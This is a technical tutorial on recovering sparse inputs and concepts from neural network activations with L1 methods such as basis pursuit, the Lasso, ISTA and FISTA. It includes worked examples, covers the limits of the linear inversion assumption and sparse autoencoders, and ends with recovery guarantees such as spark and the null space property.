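# Recovering sparse inputs from neural network activations with L1 methods, and where the linear assumption fails

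## What it means to recover a sparse input from activations

Sparse recovery means working out a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a shorter list of measurements. The theory, called compressed sensing, is about twenty years old. *Compressive Sensing* (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026) lists medical imaging, radar and astronomy among its uses. Researchers also apply it to neural networks, where the measurements are activations (numbers from inside the network) and the long list records which of many possible words, objects or concepts were present in the input.

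Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of learned weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The $d$ numbers that a layer outputs for one network input $x$ are its activation vector, $h$, and $d$ is the layer's width. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, $d$ is 2,304. The feature map is the whole function from $x$ to $h$, including every layer in between, and it is usually nonlinear.

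A sentence about a tax dispute touches on law, money and perhaps a particular town, but not on volcanoes, chess openings or thousands of other possible topics. If $x$ has one entry for each of $n$ possible topics, nearly all of its entries are zero for this sentence. The same is true for almost any other sentence, though the few non-zero entries differ. A vector with at most $k$ non-zero entries is $k$-sparse, and the positions of those entries are its support.

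We also assume that each topic, whenever it is present, adds its own fixed pattern to the activation vector $h$. For example, law pushes $h$ in one direction and money pushes it in another. These patterns are the columns of a matrix $A$, called the dictionary, which has $d$ rows and $n$ columns.

The input can have more entries than the layer has dimensions ($n > d$). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, where a "feature" is whatever an entry of $x$ stands for. They trained small networks that do this. One network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept more than two,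 in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active too, but this does little harm when features are rare because they are seldom active together.

### Two tasks that share the mathematics

In what one might call input recovery, $x$ is an actual input to a known network. It could be a word in "one-hot" form, which is a list as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. A text of $T$ words is then $T$ such lists end to end, with exactly $T$ non-zero entries. The input could also be a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the order of the words.

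Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, represented each document by the sum of its words' vectors, so $h = Ax$ holds exactly and $A$ is known. They then tried to recover the words by L1 minimisation, which picks the $x$ with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy the equation. On film reviews, word vectors trained on Amazon product reviews gave near-perfect recovery at half the dimension that random vectors needed. On random collections of words, however, the trained vectors did worse than the random ones (reported at $d = 200$). Training gives similar vectors to words that occur together, which helps recovery for real documents but hurts it for arbitrary collections. Whether recovery works therefore depends on which sparse vectors occur, as well as on how many non-zeros they have.

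That experiment is entirely linear. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the words pass through many nonlinear layers to produce $h$. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) poses the problem in this setting, where the task is to find the text from the last layer's activation vectors, one per position.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer language model with smooth activation functions, different prompts almost surely lead to different activation vectors. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from left to right. At each position it tries candidate tokens (the words or word pieces that the model reads), runs the network on them, and keeps the one whose activations match.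 It doesn't use a linear approximation of the network. The proof shows that $h$ determines $x$, but it doesn't establish that a sparse *linear* solver can find $x$.

Concept recovery is the more speculative task. The network's actual input is pixels or text, and the researcher assumes that a short list of concepts underlies the activations. Both $x$ and $A$ are unknown, so the researcher has to estimate $A$ from a large collection of activation vectors, now mostly with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained for that purpose.

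An early example is words with several meanings, such as "bank", which has one vector but at least two senses. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that the vector of such a word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. They approximately recovered the sense vectors with sparse coding, which explains each word vector with a few columns of a learned dictionary, here about 2,000 recurring "discourse atoms". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply the same picture to images. There are many kinds of object in the world, but any one photograph shows only a few, and the layer has fewer dimensions than there are kinds.

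Researchers can check a recovered input by comparing it with the original. They can check recovered concepts this way only in artificial data where the experimenter planted the concepts.

### The linear inversion assumption

Both tasks, when researchers attack them with L1 methods, rest on the same equation:

$$h \approx Ax + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the layer's output when nothing in particular is present. This is the linear inversion assumption. Grant it, subtract $b$, and what remains is a set of linear equations for a sparse unknown.

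The assumption requires only the step from features to activations to be linear. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the pixels or words. Klindt and colleagues tested the assumption directly by running pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together through a vision network. The activation vectors for the two separate pictures added up to something close to the vector for the combined picture. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations ($p < 10^{-5}$) but not in the raw pixels ($p \approx 0.88$). The result was roughly additive even though drawing a picture of a concept and processing that picture with the network are both nonlinear operations. This is encouraging, but ten examples with two concepts each are little evidence about a scene with twenty, and the measure they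 used, cosine similarity, ignores the lengths of the vectors.

Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that, for networks trained to classify, the best possible activations are linear in the underlying concepts, apart from components that the classifier does not use, if the layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. With fewer dimensions, the activations are generically nonlinear. In the linear case, the concepts can still outnumber the layer's dimensions, as long as the labels depend on them only through a smaller number of combinations.

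### Why sparsity can single out one answer

When $n$ exceeds $d$, there are more unknowns than equations. For example, let $d = 2$, $n = 3$, $h = (2,2)$ and $b = 0$, with dictionary columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Then $x = (t,\,t,\,2-t)$ fits for every number $t$, including $(0,0,2)$ and $(2,2,0)$. The same thing happens with any dictionary with more columns than rows, because the columns can be combined to give zero using coefficients that are not all zero, and adding any nonzero multiple of those coefficients to one solution gives another.

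Only $(0,0,2)$ has a single non-zero entry, though. Anyone who knows in advance that just one thing was present can name it.

Chou and colleagues prove that, in general, no two different $k$-sparse vectors give the same $h$ exactly when every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent. The difference of two $k$-sparse vectors has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If both vectors produce the same $h$, then $A$ sends their difference to zero, and independent columns allow that only if the vectors are equal. In the small example, any two columns are independent, so $h$ determines any 1-sparse vector. For $k = 2$, one would need four independent columns in two dimensions, which is impossible. For example, if the true vector had been $(2,2,0)$, the sparsest explanation of $h$ would have been wrong.

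Knowing that the solution is unique doesn't provide a way to find it. Trying every possible support is infeasible, because there are more than $10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 active features from 3,200 candidates. The Lasso and related methods avoid this search by penalising the sum of absolute values instead of the number of non-zeros.

### Represented linearly, accessible linearly

People often say that a network "represents a feature linearly" to mean either of two things, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that $h$ is a sum of directions, one per feature, each scaled by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that each feature has one fixed linear probe, a vector whose inner product with $h$ gives the feature's value to within a small error, whatever else is active.

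Their illustration has a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not at right angles. A probe for cat can still be perfect, because it only has to be perpendicular to the happy direction, which is possible in two dimensions. When there are more features than dimensions, not every probe can be perpendicular to every other feature's direction, so some probes pick up traces of other features.

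Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an extreme case, two features in a single dimension. Let $h = x_1 - x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The representation is linear by construction. Yet the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A slightly cleverer rule takes a positive $h$ to mean the first feature and a negative $h$ to mean the second. It goes wrong only when both are on, and explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, about 95% when $p = 0.05$. (When both are on, $h$ is zero, the same as when neither is, and no decoder can tell the difference.)

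A sparse solver is also a nonlinear decoder, because it chooses which columns to use separately for each $h$. L1 recovery therefore needs linear representation but not linear accessibility, which requires more width. The width needed for linear accessibility grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. If a linear probe fails, the feature may still be present and L1 recovery may still work. A successful probe for one feature, such as sentiment, does not show that the rest of $h$ is a sum of directions.

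### What would count as success

A solver's estimate $\hat{x}$ might have the right support, meaning its nonzero entries correspond exactly to the features that were present. It might also have the right coefficients, with each feature at its true strength. Or it might only reconstruct $h$, meaning $A\hat{x} + b$ is close to $h$.

A solver can recover the support but get the coefficients wrong, for example by identifying the right words in a document but miscounting them. It can also get every large coefficient nearly right but add small false entries, which makes the support wrong. The film-review experiment tested only support, since its score covered only which words were recovered. In concept recovery, a correct answer can also differ in the order and scale of the columns of $A$, because $h$ stays the same if the columns and their coefficients are reordered together, or if one column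 is doubled and its coefficient halved.

Reconstructing $h$ is much weaker than recovering the sparse input. In the example above, $(2,2,0)$ reconstructs $h$ perfectly when the true input is $(0,0,2)$, yet no entry of its support is correct. In general, any $d$ independent columns can reconstruct any $h$. Requiring sparsity makes it harder to fit $h$ well with the wrong features, but not impossible.

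Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, added up about 20 of them at a time, with some directions far more common than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the sums. All four reached 71% explained variance (the share of the variation in $h$ that the reconstruction captures). Three found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth found 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. These methods had to learn the dictionary $A$ as well as $x$, and the failure begins with $A$, because they can't find the right support with the wrong dictionary.

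A reconstruction better than 71% would not necessarily have forced the right answer, because a high score can tell us very little. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes language models in which up to 99.9% of the variance of the activations lies along a single direction. A dictionary can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance in the other directions. Separate training runs also built that one direction out of different features. Of the 50 features ranked most important in one run, 47 on average had no counterpart in another.

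How much this matters depends on what the result is for. Interpretability researchers turned to sparse recovery because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. They want to replace the $d$ numbers in $h$ with a short list of concepts that a person can understand. Monitoring a model for a particular concept requires the support to be correct at least at that concept's entry. Steering the model by adding a concept's direction to $h$, or subtracting it, requires the correct column of $A$. For tracing a computation by substituting $A\hat{x} + b$ for $h$ and running the rest of the network, reconstruction may be enough to preserve the behaviour, though the explanation is only as good as the features in it. Many researchers also want to know whether the network uses a concept. Even a perfect $\hat{x}$ would not show this, and Shi and colleagues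 treat it as a separate claim that requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change in the model's behaviour.

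## Setting up and solving the L1 problem

Suppose we know the dictionary $A$ and have subtracted the constant $b$ from $h$. The sparsest explanation of $h$ is then the solution of the L0 problem,

$$\min_x \|x\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax = h,$$

where $\|x\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries of $x$. If $h$ is only roughly a sum of columns, the constraint loosens to $\|h - Ax\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary length (the L2 norm) and $\varepsilon$ is the error we are willing to accept.

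Most of what follows uses the three-column dictionary from before, with the third column rescaled to length 1. The columns are $a_1 = (1,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1)$ and $a_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, and $h = (1,1)$. Every exact solution has the form $(t,\ t,\ \sqrt2(1-t))$. The sparsest is $(0,0,1.414)$, at $t=0$.

### Why counting non-zeros is hard

With three columns we can find the sparsest solution by eye. The L0 problem is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also give us a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

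The usual proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-hard problem that asks whether, given $3m$ items and a list of triples of items, one can choose $m$ triples that together contain every item exactly once. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026), a paper on networks that send each input to a few of many subnetworks, spells out how to turn this problem into a sparse linear system. The matrix has one row for each item and one column for each triple, with 1s in the rows of the triple's three items, and $h$ is all ones. Since each column is nonzero in only three rows, $m$ columns can cover all $3m$ rows only if no two of them overlap. An $m$-sparse solution therefore exists exactly when the cover problem has a solution. With six items and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the first and last columns add up to $h$.

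The problem remains hard when some error is allowed. *Hardness of some optimization problems over correlation polyhedra* (2026) gives the same reduction for the version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014) constructs systems in which even an approximate sparse solution reveals an exact cover. The problem also remains hard when the entries of $x$ are known to be non-negative. *Sparse Solutions to Nonnegative Linear Systems and Applications* (2015) proves this even for a solver that may use somewhat more than $k$ non-zeros.

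These are all worst-case results. Unless P = NP, no fast method works for every $A$ and $h$, but one may still work for the dictionaries and sparsity levels that matter.

### From a count to a sum

The count charges 1 for any non-zero entry, however small. Suppose we charge $|x_i|^q$ instead. As $q$ approaches zero, this approaches the count. But for any $q$ below 1 the total cost is not convex, so a solver that only moves downhill can get stuck in a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. The smallest power that gives a convex cost is $q = 1$, which is the L1 norm, $\|x\|_1 = \sum_i |x_i|$. Using it in place of the count gives basis pursuit:

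$$\min_x \|x\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax = h.$$

This problem becomes a linear program if we write $x = u - v$, with $u$ and $v$ non-negative, and minimise the sum of all their entries subject to $A(u - v) = h$. Standard software solves such programs quickly.

In the example, the candidates compare as follows.

| Solution | Non-zeros | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.707)$ | 3 | 1.707 | 1 |
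| $(0,\ 0,\ 1.414)$ | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$ | 2 | 2 | 1.414 |

Least squares, which takes the solution of smallest L2 norm, gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.707)$ and spreads $h$ over all three features. Basis pursuit gives $(0, 0, 1.414)$. Along the line of solutions, the L1 norm is $2|t| + \sqrt2\,|1-t|$. Its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at $t=0$ and $t=1$, where some entry of $x$ is zero, and the minimum must lie at one of these points. The squared L2 norm, $2t^2 + 2(1-t)^2$, is smooth and has its minimum at $t = 1/2$, where no entry is zero.

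The same result can be seen geometrically. The vectors whose L1 norm is at most some radius form the L1 ball, which in three dimensions is an octahedron with its six corners on the axes. As this ball grows from the origin, it first touches the line of solutions at a corner, $(0,0,1.414)$. A growing sphere has no corners and first touches the line at $(0.5, 0.5, 0.707)$. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) makes this preference for corners precise. In $n$ dimensions, if a point on the surface of the L1 ball has $k$ non-zero entries, the points outside the ball that are closer to it than to any other point of the ball form a cone of dimension $n-k+1$. In three dimensions, a corner is therefore the nearest point for a solid region, while a point in the middle of a face is the nearest point only for a single half-line.

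As before, the sparsest input that produces $h$ may not be the true one. If the true input were $(1,1,0)$, the network would have produced the same $h$, since $a_1 + a_2 = (1,1)$, and basis pursuit would again return $(0,0,1.414)$. A perfect L0 solver would make the same mistake, and no algorithm can avoid it without more information about which inputs are likely.

The relaxation itself can also cause recovery to fail. In four dimensions, take the columns $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, and three more that surround the diagonal between them: $(1,1,1,0)$, $(1,1,-0.5,0.866)$ and $(1,1,-0.5,-0.866)$, each divided by $\sqrt3$. Let the first two features be active with strength 1, so that $h = (1,1,0,0)$. This is the only explanation with two or fewer non-zeros, so an L0 solver would find it. But the other three columns also add up to $h$, with coefficients of 0.577 each. Their L1 norm is 1.73, compared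 with 2 for the true features, so basis pursuit returns the three false features.

### The Lasso and its optimality conditions

Real activations never equal $Ax$ exactly. Some features are missing from the dictionary, and part of the network's response is not linear. Basis pursuit has to explain all of this with extra features, because it must match $h$ exactly. The Lasso instead trades accuracy against size:

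$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\|h - Ax\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x\|_1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty on the coefficients. One can also minimise the error subject to a cap on $\|x\|_1$, or minimise $\|x\|_1$ subject to a cap on the error. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* explains that these three versions have essentially the same solutions, but no general formula converts $\lambda$ into either cap, so it makes sense to choose the version whose parameter one knows something about. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the Lasso solutions approach those of basis pursuit.

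If all the weight in the example is on $a_3$, the objective is $\frac12(\sqrt2 - x_3)^2 + \lambda x_3$, because $h$ has length $\sqrt2$ and points along $a_3$. The minimum is at $x_3 = \sqrt2 - \lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.2$ gives the solution $(0, 0, 1.214)$.

To confirm that no solution using the other columns does better, let $r = h - A\hat x$ be the residual, the part of $h$ that the solution leaves unexplained. Changing the $i$-th entry by a small amount $\delta$ changes the squared-error term by about $-\delta\, a_i^\top r$. If the entry is zero now, the change costs $\lambda|\delta|$ in penalty, so it pays only when $|a_i^\top r|$ is greater than $\lambda$. If the entry is already non-zero, moving it one way raises the penalty and moving it the other way lowers it, and the two effects must balance. Hence $\hat x$ is optimal exactly when, for every $i$,

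$$a_i^\top r = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat x_i)\ \text{ if } \hat x_i \neq 0, \qquad |a_i^\top r| \le \lambda\ \text{ if } \hat x_i = 0.$$

Because the problem is convex, $\hat x$ is a global minimum if each of its entries passes this test. In the example, the residual is $(\lambda/\sqrt2)(1,1)$. Its inner product with $a_3$ is $\lambda$, as the first condition requires, and its inner product with $a_1$ and $a_2$ is $0.707\lambda$, which is within the limit. The answer is therefore correct for every $\lambda$ below $\sqrt2$. When $\lambda$ is $\sqrt2$ or larger, $\hat x = 0$ passes the test. In general, the Lasso solution is zero once $\lambda$ reaches $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest absolute inner product between $h$ and a column.

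The conditions also give a formula for the non-zero entries. Let $S$ be the support, $A_S$ the columns in it and $s$ the signs of the coefficients. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, derives

$$\hat x_S = (A_S^\top A_S)^{-1}(A_S^\top h - \lambda s),$$

provided that the columns in $S$ are linearly independent and $S$ includes every column whose inner product with the residual reaches $\lambda$ in size. Without the term in $\lambda$, this would be ordinary least squares on the chosen columns. The extra term is shrinkage, a bias that remains even when the support is perfect. For columns at right angles, each coefficient loses exactly $\lambda$. For two unit-length columns with cosine similarity $\rho$, each loses $\lambda/(1+\rho)$ if the coefficients have the same sign, but $\lambda/(1-\rho)$ if the signs differ. At $\rho = 0.9$ the second figure is $10\lambda$, enough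 to wipe out a moderately strong feature.

Tibshirani also shows that the solution is unique for almost every dictionary with continuous-valued entries, and that a unique solution has at most $d$ non-zeros when $n$ exceeds $d$. Neither result guarantees that the solution matches the true input. For Gemma-2-2B, the solution could in principle have 2,304 non-zeros when only 20 features were present. The Lasso solution in the three-column example is unique but wrong if the true input was $(1,1,0)$.

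### Solving it with ISTA and FISTA

The penalty has a kink at zero, so plain gradient descent almost never lands exactly on zero. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, dealt with this by alternating two steps. Their method is now usually called ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Starting from $x = 0$, each iteration first takes a gradient step on the squared error alone,

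$$z = x + \eta A^\top(h - Ax),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It then applies a soft threshold to every entry of $z$:

$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \eta\lambda,\ 0).$$

Entries smaller in magnitude than $\eta\lambda$ become exactly zero, and all others move towards zero by $\eta\lambda$. This is the exact solution of a Lasso problem with a single unknown. A squared penalty would instead divide every entry by a constant, which shrinks entries but never makes them zero.

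The usual step size is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$. In the example that eigenvalue is 2, so $\eta = 1/2$, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.1. At the starting point $x = 0$, the residual is $(1,1)$, and its inner products with the columns are 1, 1 and 1.414. Multiplying these by $\eta$ gives $z = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707)$, and subtracting 0.1 from each entry gives the first iterate, $(0.4, 0.4, 0.607)$. The residual is now $(0.171, 0.171)$. The next gradient step gives $(0.485, 0.485, 0.728)$, and subtracting 0.1 again gives the second iterate, $(0.385, 0.385, 0.628)$.

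| Iteration | $x$ | $Ax$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.400,\ 0.400,\ 0.607)$ | $(0.829,\ 0.829)$ |
| 2 | $(0.385,\ 0.385,\ 0.628)$ | $(0.829,\ 0.829)$ |
| 28 | $(0.005,\ 0.005,\ 1.166)$ | $(0.829,\ 0.829)$ |
| 29 | $(0,\ 0,\ 1.187)$ | $(0.839,\ 0.839)$ |
| Limit | $(0,\ 0,\ 1.214)$ | $(0.859,\ 0.859)$ |

The reconstruction $Ax$ does not change between iterations 1 and 28. The algorithm only moves weight from the first two features to the third, which lowers the L1 norm without changing the error. A stopping test based only on reconstruction error would end the run after two iterations, with all three features non-zero. Checking the optimality conditions is safer. At iteration 2, the inner products of the residual with $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 0.171, but they should be 0.2 for non-zero entries.

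FISTA, the fast version of ISTA, adds momentum. Before each gradient step it moves a little further in the direction of the last change, to

$$q = x^{(t)} + \frac{s_t - 1}{s_{t+1}}\left(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)}\right), \qquad s_{t+1} = \tfrac12\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + 4s_t^2}\right),\quad s_1 = 1,$$

and applies the gradient step and threshold at $q$. The gap between the current cost and the best possible cost then shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ after $t$ iterations, against $1/t$ for ISTA. In the example the first two iterates are the same as before, because the momentum starts at zero, but the false entries vanish at iteration 13 instead of 29. The third entry then overshoots to about 1.26 before it settles at 1.214.

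Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used FISTA on the activations of two language models, including Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of 16,384 columns. They say it typically takes 100 to 300 iterations. They suggest computing the matrix $I - \eta A^\top A$ once, so each iteration needs only one matrix multiplication. That saves work only when $n$ is less than $2d$. For Gemma, multiplying by the precomputed matrix takes 268 million multiplications, while multiplying by $A$ and then by $A^\top$ takes about 75 million. Since the problem is convex, the starting point affects only the speed. In their tests, starting FISTA from a sparse autoencoder's output gave the same recovery after 100 iterations as starting from zero.

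### Choices before and after solving

We first need to subtract the constant $b$ from $h$, because any constant left in it will show up as features. If $b = (0.5, 0)$ is left in, $h$ becomes $(1.5, 1)$ in the example and basis pursuit returns $(0.5, 0, 1.414)$, where the first feature is false. Barin-Pacela and colleagues subtracted the constant that a sparse autoencoder had learned along with its dictionary. The average activation vector is an easier substitute, but it equals $b$ plus $A$ times the average of $x$, so subtracting it gives every absent feature a negative value. For a feature with strength 1 when active, that value is $-0.01$ if the feature is active 1% of the time, which a threshold will remove, and $-0.5$ if it is active half the time.

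Columns should have length 1, because the L1 norm penalizes large coefficients and a short column needs a large coefficient. Suppose $a_3$ had length 0.5. Explaining $h$ with $a_3$ alone would take a coefficient of 2.83, so basis pursuit would choose the less sparse solution $(1,1,0)$, whose L1 norm is only 2. If all columns have length 1, this cannot happen to a feature that is active alone, because writing one unit vector as a combination of others takes coefficients whose absolute values sum to at least 1. After solving, dividing each coefficient by the original length of its column restores the original units. If the dictionary is also being learned, column lengths must be limited. Otherwise the learning algorithm can keep lengthening the columns and shrinking the coefficients until the penalty has no effect.

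If the entries of $x$ are word counts or record how strongly a concept is present, they cannot be negative, and the solver should enforce this. The soft threshold becomes $\max(z_i - \eta\lambda, 0)$, which is a ReLU with a negative bias. The constraint rules out explanations in which two features cancel. In the example, it reduces the line of solutions to the segment from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, which still contains both $(0,0,1.414)$ and $(1,1,0)$.

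The hardest choice is $\lambda$. The optimality conditions suggest that it should be at least as large as the largest inner product, in absolute value, between the noise and the column of any absent feature. Otherwise, even if a perfect solution left only the noise as residual, an absent feature would have to enter the solution. For independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the largest of $n$ such inner products is typically around $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or $4.4\sigma$ for 16,384 columns. In a neural network, though, much of the "noise" is the nonlinear part of the layer's response, which depends on the input and may line up with particular columns, so the Gaussian figure is at best a starting point.

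The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the activations. If $h$ doubles, $\lambda$ must double to give the same support. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed fraction of $\lambda_{\max}$ corrects for this, except in models like those of Delisle and Tan, where one huge direction in the activations alone can determine $\lambda_{\max}$. Tuning $\lambda$ by counting non-zeros is also risky, because a larger $\lambda$ usually gives a sparser solution but occasionally a denser one.

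If the true $x$ is known, one can choose $\lambda$ by trying many values. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this for $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 2, using artificial data and the true dictionary. Recovery was best between about 0.1 and 0.5, where the correlation between recovered and true entries peaked at around 0.95. These penalties are large, since the true strengths lay between 0 and 1. But correlation ignores overall scale, so it is a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$ for anyone who needs the strengths themselves.

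Refitting by ordinary least squares on only the columns the Lasso selected, without the penalty, can remove the shrinkage. In the example this turns 1.214 back into 1.414. Sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shrink their features too. Refitting helps only if the support is right. If the true input was $(1,1,0)$, the refit gives the absent feature its full strength and brings the reconstruction error to zero, which makes the wrong answer look better than before. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested refitting on artificial data with 5,000 features, 10 of them active. They refitted the coefficients on supports chosen by sparse autoencoders, and recovery got worse. Even for the autoencoder that chose the right number of features, only about 3% of the chosen features were correct.

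### Attacking the count directly

Some solvers work on the L0 problem directly, without a guarantee of finding its best solution. Matching pursuit builds the support one column at a time. It picks the column with the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the coefficient, subtracts the column's contribution, and repeats. In the three-column example, it picks $a_3$, assigns it a coefficient of 1.414, and finishes in one step, with no shrinkage and no $\lambda$ to choose.

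Matching pursuit does less well when active columns overlap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider $h = \alpha_1 a_1 + \alpha_2 a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are unit-length columns with cosine similarity $\rho$. If the method selects $a_1$ first, it assigns it the coefficient $\alpha_1 + \rho\alpha_2$, which includes part of the second column's contribution. With true strengths 1 and 0.8 and $\rho = 0.5$, it assigns 1.4 and then 0.6. They count this against matching pursuit, since the Lasso adjusts all coefficients together. But a common variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits every chosen coefficient by least squares after each step, and here it would recover 1 and 0.8 exactly.

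The more serious weakness is that neither version can drop a column once it has chosen it. In the three-column example, with $a_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $a_2 = (0,1,0)$, we now tilt the third column out of the plane of the other two, to about $(0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$. If the true input is $(1,1,0)$, then $h = (1,1,0)$ too. The inner products with $h$ are 1, 1 and 1.2, so both versions first choose the third column, whose feature is absent. If we allow only two steps, because we know that two features are active, the result must contain this false feature. Basis pursuit recovers the true input, since the three columns are now independent and only one exact solution exists. The Lasso with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives roughly $(0.86, 0.86, 0.07)$. Its support is also wrong, but removing coefficients below 0.1 and refitting gives the true input.

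Iterative hard thresholding takes the same gradient step as ISTA, then keeps the $k$ largest entries as they are and sets the rest to zero. In the original three-column example, with $k = 1$ and step size $1/2$, the third entry goes from 0.707 to 1.061 to 1.237, halving its distance to 1.414 each time. *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) proves a similar rate for any $A$ that, suitably scaled, nearly preserves the length of every $3k$-sparse vector. For a $k$-sparse $x$, the error after $t$ iterations is then at most $2^{-t}\|x\|_2 + 4\|e\|_2$, where $e$ is the noise. Each iteration takes about as much computation as one of ISTA, and the method also extends to nonlinear maps.

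The user must supply $k$ instead of $\lambda$, which is awkward for activations because the number of active features is unknown and changes from one input to the next. Even with the correct $k$, the algorithm may not recover the true input. If the true input in the example is $(1,1,0)$ and we set $k = 2$, the first gradient step gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.707)$. The algorithm keeps the third entry and one of the other two, then converges to $(0,0,1.414)$.

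## When recovery is guaranteed if the map is linear

Recovery failed in two ways in the previous section's examples. In the three-column example, a sparser input gave the same $h$ as the true one. In the example with five columns in four dimensions, the true input was the sparsest, but basis pursuit returned three false features. Several conditions on the dictionary $A$ rule out one or both failures. They all assume that $A$ is known and the map is linear, so $h = Ax$ after subtracting $b$, possibly with noise.

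### Spark and the null space property

The spark of $A$ is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2k$, every $2k$ columns are independent, so by the earlier argument no two $k$-sparse inputs produce the same $h$. Any $d+1$ columns in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$, and a dictionary with random continuous entries almost surely reaches this maximum. With such a dictionary, no two inputs with up to 2,048 active features would share an activation vector in a layer of width 4,096.

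This guarantee has limited practical use. Computing the spark of a given matrix is typically intractable, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out. Even a large spark does not guarantee robustness to noise, since two quite different inputs may produce activation vectors that differ only in the sixth decimal place. Uniqueness also helps only a solver that can search through all supports. For example, the five-column dictionary has spark 5, the largest possible in four dimensions, so every 2-sparse input produces a different $h$, but basis pursuit still fails to recover $(1,1,0,0,0)$.

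The null space property describes exactly when basis pursuit succeeds. The null space of $A$ contains the vectors $w$ with $Aw = 0$. Adding such a $w$ to $x$ leaves $h$ unchanged, so each $w$ is a way to trade some features for others. Let $S$ be the support of $x$, and split $w$ into its entries on $S$, written $w_S$, and its entries everywhere else, written $w_{S^c}$. The property holds for $S$ if

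$$\|w_S\|_1 < \|w_{S^c}\|_1 \quad\text{for every non-zero } w \text{ with } Aw = 0.$$

Changing $x$ by $w$ then lowers the L1 norm on the features in $S$ by at most $\|w_S\|_1$ and raises it on the others by $\|w_{S^c}\|_1$, which is larger. Every other input that produces the same $h$ therefore has a larger L1 norm than $x$, and basis pursuit returns $x$. Conversely, if some $w$ violates the condition, then $w_S$ and $-w_{S^c}$ produce the same $h$, and the L1 norm of $-w_{S^c}$ is no larger than that of $w_S$. Basis pursuit is then not guaranteed to return $w_S$, even if that was the true input.

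In the five-column dictionary, the null space consists of the multiples of $(1,\ 1,\ -0.577,\ -0.577,\ -0.577)$. The first two entries have an L1 norm of 2 and the other three have 1.73, so the property fails for the first two features. It holds for each of the other nine pairs, so basis pursuit recovers every input that uses one of those pairs. Even for the first two features, recovery fails only when both have the same sign, so basis pursuit would recover $(1,-1,0,0,0)$.

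To guarantee recovery of all $k$-sparse inputs, the property must hold for every support of size $k$, and there are too many supports to check one by one.

### Coherence

The coherence $M$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns of $A$. It only involves pairs of columns, so we can compute it from $A^\top A$. In *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, Khodak (2018) contrasts coherence with the null space property and the restricted isometry property, which are hard to verify.

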